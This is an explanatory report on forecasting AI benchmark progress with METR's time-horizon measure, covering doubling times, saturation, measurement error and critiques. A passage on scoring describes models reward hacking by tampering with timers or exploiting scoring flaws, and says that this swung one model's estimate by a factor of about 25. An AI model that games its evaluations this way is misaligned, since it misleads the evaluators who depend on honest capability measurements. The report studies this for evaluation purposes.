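# Forecasting AI benchmark progress and judging new models against the trend

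## What it means for a model to match a trend

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how well future AI models will do on standard tests, usually by extending the results of earlier models. This has some chance of working because those results have risen fairly steadily for years, even as companies changed how they build the models. A model matches the trend if its result is close to what a forecaster would have predicted from the earlier results alone. Such a model can still be the best in the world, and often is when the trend is steep.

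### Benchmarks and their ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, describes several of the best known. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from real projects, and OSWorld has 361 simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath contains very hard math problems whose answers a program can check. The frontier is the best result achieved by any model released up to a given date, so a weaker new model doesn't lower it.

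Scores on a percentage scale tend to follow an S-curve. They rise slowly while nearly every task is too hard, quickly once many tasks come within reach, and slowly again near the top, where few unsolved tasks remain. Some of those remaining tasks may be faulty. According to analyses that Epoch AI cites, 5 to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified probably contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 90%. A three-point gain near that ceiling may therefore reflect as much progress as a twenty-point gain in the middle of the range.

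A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a ratio, R, which is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the expected statistical error in that gap. The paper's saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the error. On an invented benchmark of 400 questions, if the best model scores 70% and the fifth-best 40%, R is 2 and the index is about 0.02, so the test still separates the models well. With scores of 93% and 90%, the index is about 0.89. Akhtar and colleagues use the word "saturation" only when the top models are also near the ceiling. If the top scores are close together but lower, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

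By this measure, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks showed saturation, older ones more often. The exact share depends on how error is estimated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, treating a test of 400 questions as if it had 20, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. When they used the full number instead, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same saturation category.

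Saturation makes it difficult to compare models released years apart. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that a search for GPT-4's scores on eight leading benchmarks found only one, from a later version of the model. On SWE-bench Verified, which had not saturated, GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the problems, and GPT-5, from August 2025, solved 65%.

One way around the problem is to use a measure with no fixed maximum, such as the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it is predicted to complete with 50% probability. This can grow from seconds to months, but evaluators can still run out of tasks hard enough to measure it. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI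 Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Doublings and the logarithmic scale

Suppose the frontier time horizon is 1 hour today and doubles every six months. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for a real series.

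| Month | Time horizon | Gain in hours | Ratio to the previous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | – |
| 6 | 2 hours | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 8 hours | 4 | 2 |

The growth rate in this series is constant, yet each gain in hours is twice the one before. At month 18 a newspaper could truthfully report the largest improvement on record, and it could do so again six months later. On a chart with a linear scale, the early results look flat and the latest one rises steeply, wherever the series stops.

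A logarithmic scale removes this effect by giving equal ratios equal distances, so that the step from 1 to 2 hours is as tall as the step from 4 to 8. If H₀ is the horizon at the start and d the doubling time, meaning the number of months in which the frontier time horizon doubles, then the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d, so steady progress appears as a straight line with slope 1/d, and a lasting change of pace appears as a bend. METR found that a line of this kind fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth in hours, and better than a hyperbola, which curves upward even on a logarithmic scale.

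Modest differences in doubling time soon lead to large differences in time horizon. A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year and 11 in two years. At three and a half months, the factors are about 11 and 116. Fox therefore advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the latest point in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. The slope also seems to be more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times behind the estimates and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

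A straight line on this scale does not mean that every step is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the wider objection that no measure of AI has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, so nobody can strictly say that a model was a "big leap" or a "small increment". This is a good objection to claims about how much better a model is, but it matters less for forecasting, which needs only a scale on which past results help to predict the next one.

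### Smooth progress, stepwise results

The public sees AI progress in steps because companies release models every few weeks or months. Between releases, the public frontier stays the same, no matter how fast companies are progressing internally.

The size of a jump between releases depends on the wait before it as well as on the pace of progress. In the invented series, suppose that ability grows smoothly but can be observed only through releases. Five months in, the underlying horizon is about 1.8 hours but the public frontier is still 1 hour, which might look like a plateau. A release at month 6 then doubles the frontier. If the company had waited until month 9, the frontier would have gone from 1 hour to 2.8 hours and looked like a breakthrough. If it had released an interim model at month 3, the month 6 model would have improved on its predecessor by only 41%, and some customers would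 have been disappointed. All of these releases lie exactly on the same trend line.

Measurement also adds a delay. A time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not evaluate every model. In May 2026, its list of recent models without an estimate included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When the chart shows no improvement for a while, it may be because nobody has released a better model or because METR has not finished measuring one.

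### Forecasts, gaps and updates

A baseline forecast is the result to expect if the past trend continues, stated with a range. For month 24 of the invented series, the forecast is 16 hours. The range is a prediction interval, which should contain the next result with a stated probability. A forecaster might give an 80% interval of 10 to 26 hours, and would then expect about one result in five to fall outside it even if the trend has not changed.

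The gap from trend is how far a result lies above or below the baseline forecast, expressed in months of progress:

gap = d × log₂(observed horizon ÷ forecast horizon).

If the model at month 24 reaches 20 hours, it is about two months ahead of the trend. If it reaches 12 hours, it is two and a half months behind. Both results fall inside the interval. Measuring the gap in months is convenient because beating the forecast by four hours would be an enormous surprise early in the series and a trivial one later.

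An update is a change in one's probabilities after seeing a new result. For example, someone updates if they gave a faster trend a 20% chance before a release and give it a 30% chance afterwards.

Every growth curve flattens eventually, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives a reason to expect a trend to continue by default. If nobody understands what causes a trend, the median guess for how much longer it will last is the time since it last changed. That guess can be far off, and it is shorter for a pace that began two years ago than for one that has held for seven.

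### Three questions about a new model

People ask whether a new model is better than the last one, whether it is better than the trend predicted, and whether it matters in practice. These questions can have different answers, but people easily confuse them, as they did when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

On the forum LessWrong, tdko noted that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous leader, and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

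GPT-5 did not beat the trend. The forecaster Peter Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that his model had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. The measured result was slightly below the prediction and well within the interval. The shortfall equals a month and a half of progress at the doubling time of about 135 days that Greenblatt (2025) gave for that year in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

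Wildeford argued that GPT-5 was a large practical gain for ordinary users. He estimated that about 98% of people on ChatGPT paid nothing. These users now had a faster model that made fewer things up, and they no longer had to choose between confusingly named versions.

Even so, the reception was gloomy. One researcher told Krietzberg (2025), in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, that the model would be better but was "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting". The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-5*, attributed this partly to intermediate models having already delivered much of the improvement since GPT-4, which made the last step look small.

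A model can also match the trend but be less useful in practice than its benchmark results suggest. METR cautions that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from a capability index (a single scale estimated from many benchmarks) with task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated figures were 33 and 41 times longer. This gap is a strong reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of the everyday work a model can do. But because the internal work involves different and messier tasks, the gap does not show that a forecast of the next benchmark result would be wrong.

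### Two claims about surprise

The claim to be tested is that people react to how a new model compares with the last one, when only its gap from the trend should change a forecast. Releases certainly attract a lot of attention. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) described people using numerology to guess a launch date. If the claim is right, much of the excitement and disappointment is not evidence of where AI is heading, because a forecaster already expected a better model at about that time.

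People hold different forecasts, so a result that matches the old trend can still give those who expected faster progress a reason to change their minds. Greenblatt had found the case for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, perhaps as far as an 8-hour horizon by August. AI 2027, a widely read scenario, assumed that doublings would come increasingly fast, and participants in tdko's discussion took GPT-5 as strong evidence against that curve. How much a result should change a forecast depends on how far it is from what the forecaster expected, including any weight they gave to faster or slower trends.

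The rival claim is that many people had good reason to be surprised, because progress sped up. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, most experts failed to foresee the language models of 2022 and 2023, and the pace has risen since. Greenblatt put the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a later analysis, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Other scales also show signs of acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

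Forecasters who extended the trend could still underestimate progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By late February, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have risen from 5 hours to only about 6.4, so the new model was about six months ahead of the old pace. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the mood around METR's chart had gone from "feverish to panicked".

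The result gave both the alarmed public and the careful forecaster some grounds for surprise, though how much is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement alone could not rule out the old pace. Cotra also relied on other evidence, including the model's success, at least some of the time, on 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours. Fithian's finding casts doubt on the earlier part of the speed-up. Frontier horizons passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes between 2023 and early 2025, and if tasks in that range are nearly equal in difficulty, horizons would have doubled quickly there even if skill grew at a constant rate. That cannot explain fast doublings at horizons of several hours.

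A person can be wrong to be surprised by a model that falls on the trend line, and right to be alarmed a year later that the trend's slope has changed. To distinguish these cases, people need forecasts with ranges, written down beforehand, because launch-day reactions are not enough.

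## How time horizons are measured and how precise they are

METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, recording how often the model succeeds on the same tasks, and fitting a curve to the results. Several steps require judgment calls, and some of these change the estimate by more than the difference between one leading model and the next.

### Writing the tasks and timing people

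In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) built the first version of the task suite, the collection of tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons. Its 170 tasks included 97 from HCAST, a set of software problems that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours, and seven from RE-Bench, which contains eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. METR wrote the other 66, which were single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, because the oldest models in the trend could do almost nothing longer. GPT-2, from 2019, has an estimated horizon of 2 seconds.

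In a three-second task, the model must identify which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it must find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it must write a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules it infers from examples. In an eight-hour task, it must make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without changing what the tool does.

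METR counts a task as long only if it can't be divided into short, independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system can count as a long task because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Kwa and colleagues measured how long tasks take humans by collecting more than 800 timed attempts, totaling about 2,500 hours, from professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. The researchers had no human timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated the lengths of those themselves.

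When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that ordinary averages would have made the human times about 25% longer.

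METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it estimates how long tasks take. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. Kwa defends the exclusion by saying that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. When ErnestScribbler included the failures, the estimated time horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

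The people in these experiments also start without any knowledge of the project. That makes the comparison with a model fair, but they take longer than someone who knows the project would. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers to fix real issues in METR's own code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a new hire or freelancer roughly two hours.

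### Running the models and checking for cheating

A model on its own only produces text, so METR runs it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its exchanges with them. Staff choose and adjust the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then test the model on a separate set. METR now runs each model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs per model, and counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. For RE-Bench, that is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

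A model can also pass a task by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the work. For example, it might tamper with the timer in a task about speed. METR looks for reward hacking by hand, with keyword searches and with other language models. Several people then review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary.

How those runs are scored can affect the estimate more than anything else in the procedure. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. The larger figure is about 25 times the smaller, or more than four and a half doublings.

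Neither way of scoring is clearly right. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the run as a success overstates what METR observed. But the model might have completed the task honestly if there had been no loophole, in which case counting the run as a failure understates its ability. The upper estimate of 270 hours also depends on extending a curve to nine times the length of the longest task, since the suite METR used that spring had no task longer than 30 hours.

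### Fitting the curve

Let t be the human time of a task in minutes and p the model's chance of success. As t grows, p falls, but it has to stay between 0 and 1. METR therefore works with the log-odds of success,

logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which can take any value. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50% and ln 4, or about 1.39, when p is 80%. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen write METR's original model as

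logit p = α − β·log₂(t).

Here α is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, because log₂(1) is 0. The slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. For each AI model, a computer searches for the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

At the 50% horizon the log-odds are 0. Then β·log₂(t) = α, so

H₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

At the 80% horizon the log-odds are ln 4, which gives

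H₈₀ = 2^((α − ln 4)/β) = H₅₀ × 2^(−ln 4/β).

A hypothetical model with α = 4.8 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or 4 hours 16 minutes.

| Human time | log₂(t) | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 4.8 | 99% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 17 hours 4 minutes | 10 | −1.2 | 23% |

The 80% horizon is 2^5.69, or about 52 minutes, roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. This ratio is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A steeper slope would narrow the gap. With β = 0.9 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 88 minutes. Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon while one is considerably more reliable on tasks of moderate length.

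The 80% figure, though, comes from a fitted curve rather than an independent measurement, and the curve's two parameters have to describe easy and hard tasks together. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the best-fitting curve may become flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon despite the improvement.

METR also gives less weight to tasks that belong to a family of similar tasks, because 16 near-variants provide less information than 16 unrelated tasks. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

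The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. METR draws task families at random from its suite, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. It refits the curve and repeats this thousands of times. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It shows how much the estimate might have changed if METR had written other tasks of the same kind. It does not account for errors in the human times or for a curve of the wrong shape.

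### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people. The most common mistake is to read it as the length of time an AI can work alone. METR reports that when models complete a task, they are typically several times faster than humans, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

A model with a two-hour time horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, so its chance of success on a particular task may be far from 50%. METR gives GPT-5 as an example. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The pattern holds across the data. Fithian calculates that if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all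 successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. The kind of job therefore matters as well as its length when deciding whether to delegate it.

The figure applies to software tasks, and horizons can differ greatly for other kinds of work. Using the same method, METR found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. In his note for METR, Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making real coffee. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should reflect hours of work reasonably well. Kwa wrote that he still did not know why.

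He also warned against assuming that people can hand an AI any task shorter than its horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each length range, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not reach 99%, and its measured horizon would be zero.

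Even an accurate time horizon does not convert directly into saved labor. If an AI needs half as many interventions, the remaining failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix. To estimate the labor saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest by hand.

### Three versions of the task suite

The first suite soon had too few difficult tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because an instruction was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. METR introduced a third version, which some call TH2, in its November 20, 2026 update.

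| | March 2025 | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 | Adds much longer and more open-ended tasks |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 | More than before |
| Human times for the long tasks | 6 of 14 measured | 5 of 31 measured | Mostly estimates |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | – |

The January expansion of the task suite made the upper bounds of the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, so much of the new information about long tasks came from researchers' estimates of how long people would take.

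Revising the task suite also changed the time horizon estimates for the same models. GPT-5's estimate rose 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%. Because estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose, the trend since 2023 became steeper. METR believes that the new tasks came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so measure something slightly different.

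Peter Wildeford's forecast of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5 was a little too high by the first suite and too low by the second. Grading it against the second figure would be unfair, because he derived it from older models measured with the first suite, and the estimate for one of them, o3, also rose by 29% under the second. A forecast needs to specify the version of the suite, or the forecaster has to recalculate it whenever METR changes the tasks.

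By the spring of 2026, the second suite was also reaching its limit. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. The last model METR added to its public list using this suite was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May. METR added the warning about measurements above 16 hours the same day.

The November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models and the skills that matter for automating AI research. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks they can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is beyond the reliable range of the January suite, so measuring it required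 the new tasks. The estimate still depends heavily on how long METR thinks people would need for the tasks.

Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They made some progress on the design task, where Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

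The difference is probably because companies can train models extensively on problems with automatically checkable answers. Such training is harder for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to recognize. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. The update is therefore evidence that the trend in checkable software work is continuing and that models perform worse at judgment, but it provides little evidence about whether their judgment is improving more slowly.

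### Where the error comes from

On the first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote for METR that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Intervals had usually run from about half the estimate to about double it, but they widened as models approached the limit of what the suite could measure.

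In March 2026, METR published a research note on the choices behind the estimates, after correcting a mistake in its calculation. The software had included regularization, a penalty that pulls estimates toward simpler values, which made the curves slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tested other choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which was closest to the upper end of the task suite. The table combines METR's results with the November reanalysis by ErnestScribbler.

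| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually 5–10% either way, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | METR |
| Random error in human times | Perhaps 30% lower at the frontier, with 0–60% possible | METR |
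| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Systematic error in human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

These effects overlap, so they can't be added together. Most of METR's alternative choices lower the frontier estimates, but counting failed human attempts raises them.

Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures can raise the measured 50% horizon. A steep curve would make such failures almost impossible, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. METR also tried various other curves and fitting methods, and for this model the results differed by a factor of about 1.5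 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on held-out tasks.

The human times contain large errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of 4. Even if these errors are random, they bias results on the longest tasks. The longest listed times are disproportionately overestimates, so a model that solves those tasks gets too much credit.

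To estimate how noise in the human times affects horizons, METR added artificial noise, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It estimated that removing the noise would lower horizons by about 30%, with a wide range around that figure. As a simpler check, it capped all task times at 8 hours. This lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, which suggests that the long horizons aren't caused by a few wildly overestimated task times.

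Fithian's finding about tasks of 2 to 30 minutes came from relaxing another assumption, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. He and Nguyen replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), shared by all the models. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Their versions predicted held-out results better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

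They also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, this chart was almost identical to METR's. METR's trend line may therefore track ability on these tasks well but hours less accurately, at least in the flat stretch. That is fairly reassuring for predicting the next result. But the straight relationship may not continue into tasks that take people weeks, and finding out would require building such tasks.

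In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler explains why the doubling time can be right even when the horizons are wrong. If METR has overestimated every human time by the same factor c, every horizon H becomes cH, and log₂(cH) = log₂ c + log₂ H. The line on the logarithmic chart moves up by log₂ c, and its slope stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so it would move the date at which the trend reaches any given horizon by about eight months if the doubling time is seven months, or about five months if it is four.

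An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend. If a model's measured horizon is 1 hour and its successor's is 8 hours a year later, the horizon has apparently doubled three times in 12 months, or once every four months. But if METR had overestimated the length of the long tasks by a factor of two and the short ones not at all, the true increase would be from 1 hour to 4, or one doubling every six months. The same error would hardly matter over the full period, from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes, because miscounting one of nearly 12 doublings changes the average pace by less than a tenth.

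Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this problem about 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no human timings. ErnestScribbler pointed out a related bias that he could not test with the public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the true trend would be steeper than measured. He found that doubling times move by less than 10% across the variations he could run, which did not include this one.

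### Criticisms and replies

*How to game the METR plot* argued that very few tasks had shaped public discussion of AI in 2025. Leading models that year had horizons between 1 and 4 hours, and the data contained just 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without intending to.

METR accepts much of this. Kwa wrote that the suite was originally large enough, but that its lack of tasks of two hours or more was becoming a problem. METR also tested whether models did unusually well on the 15% of tasks with public instructions and solutions. Most did not, but Opus 4.6 was the exception, and its horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left those tasks out.

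Most of that drop came from the RE-Bench tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was also strong on similar problems, so the improvement may well be real. Even so, five tasks out of 228 accounted for most of a 40% difference. METR's test also doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a company that knows only the topic of a private task can still train for it.

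Other critics think the tasks are too artificial. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. A suite of self-contained, automatically scored problems cannot establish that. Naam's comparison with company data also supports this criticism. Faisal reports that Naam put the 80%-reliability horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

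Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues did not rule out slower progress on the full range of work that software engineers do. METR later found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different levels. It also found that success rates were substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

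The replies support the slope better than the level, and Naam disputes the slope as well. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. This is the most direct evidence against applying the trend to ordinary work, but it covers only a few months at one company. Employees may also give models harder jobs as the models improve, which would hold down the measured horizon.

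METR has no real answer to Lewis's objection about unequal steps, and the flat stretch is an example of them. Fithian's response is to publish the relationship between human time and difficulty next to the horizons, so that readers can see where a doubling means less. Kwa's defence of the chart is more modest than many of its popular uses. He describes it as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people, and considers the long-run slope more important than any one model's horizon.

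### What the precision allows

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The interval is fairly narrow because the horizons span a very wide range and because many errors affect all the models together. For example, if METR's two-hour tasks happen to be easy, every model that can attempt them gets a higher estimate, and the slope changes less than the individual estimates. The long-run doubling time was also nearly the same, at 196 days, whether METR used its first task suite or combined the second with the older results for early models.

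Slopes measured over one or two years are less reliable. Changing the task suite alone changed the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the recent part of the trend relies most on tasks without human timings. There is still good evidence that progress is fast, but the doubling time is not known to within a week.

If a single model's measured time horizon is off by a factor of two, the model will appear one doubling time ahead of or behind its true position. GPT-5 fell short of Wildeford's forecast by a month and a half, which is much less than one doubling time. Some of the measurement error cancels because the forecast was based on models measured on the same tasks, but not enough to make such a small gap informative.

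Time horizons can hardly be used to rank two adjacent models. When METR reran the same models on the original tasks with new evaluation software, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and the one for o3 fell from 94 to 78. GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 in August 2025 was about 25%, less than the change for Sonnet 4.5. The known errors are far too small to reverse the order of models as far apart as the early GPT-4 models, which had horizons of about 4 minutes on the second suite, and Opus 4.5, which had one of more than 5 hours.

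A forecast of the next published time horizon needs a range wide enough to cover uncertainty about both how good the model will be and how much METR's estimate will differ from the model's true ability.

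## Building a baseline forecast for the next model

To build a baseline forecast, a forecaster fits a line to the results of past frontier models, extends it to the date when they expect the next model, and puts a range around the answer. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the measure and its version, such as the 50% time horizon on METR's January 2026 task suite.
2. Keep only the models that were at the frontier on release.
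3. Choose a scale on which past progress looks straight.
4. Choose the period to fit.
5. Fit the line.
6. Add a prediction interval.
7. Write the forecast down, with its date.

The arithmetic takes a few minutes. Forecasters disagree mostly about step 4 and, when forecasting several years ahead, about whether the trend line will stay straight.

### Choosing the results

Progress looks faster or slower depending on the measure. When models must answer at once, without writing out their reasoning, their time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019, according to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5.5's time horizon under this condition was about three minutes. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) inferred the difficulty of tasks from which models solved them, converted that difficulty into the time a human would need, and found a doubling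 time of about six months. The conversion relies on METR's human completion times, so the result is not a fully independent check on METR's trend.

The frontier filter is needed because companies also release small, cheap models, which would pull the trend line down and add scatter. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, has a horizon of 101 minutes on METR's January 2026 suite. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, has a horizon of 121 minutes, so the filter excludes Opus 4. METR counted 11 of the 14 models on that suite as state of the art on release, and 17 of the 33 on the older one. Liu and colleagues instead took the best model in each two-month window, which spaces the points evenly but can include a weak model in a slow period.

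A forecast built this way applies only to the next model that sets a record. It also slightly overstates that model's ability, because a model is more likely to set a record when the measurement error is in its favor.

The horizontal axis is usually the release date. There is too little public data to use the computing power used in training instead, even though it is one of the causes of progress. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

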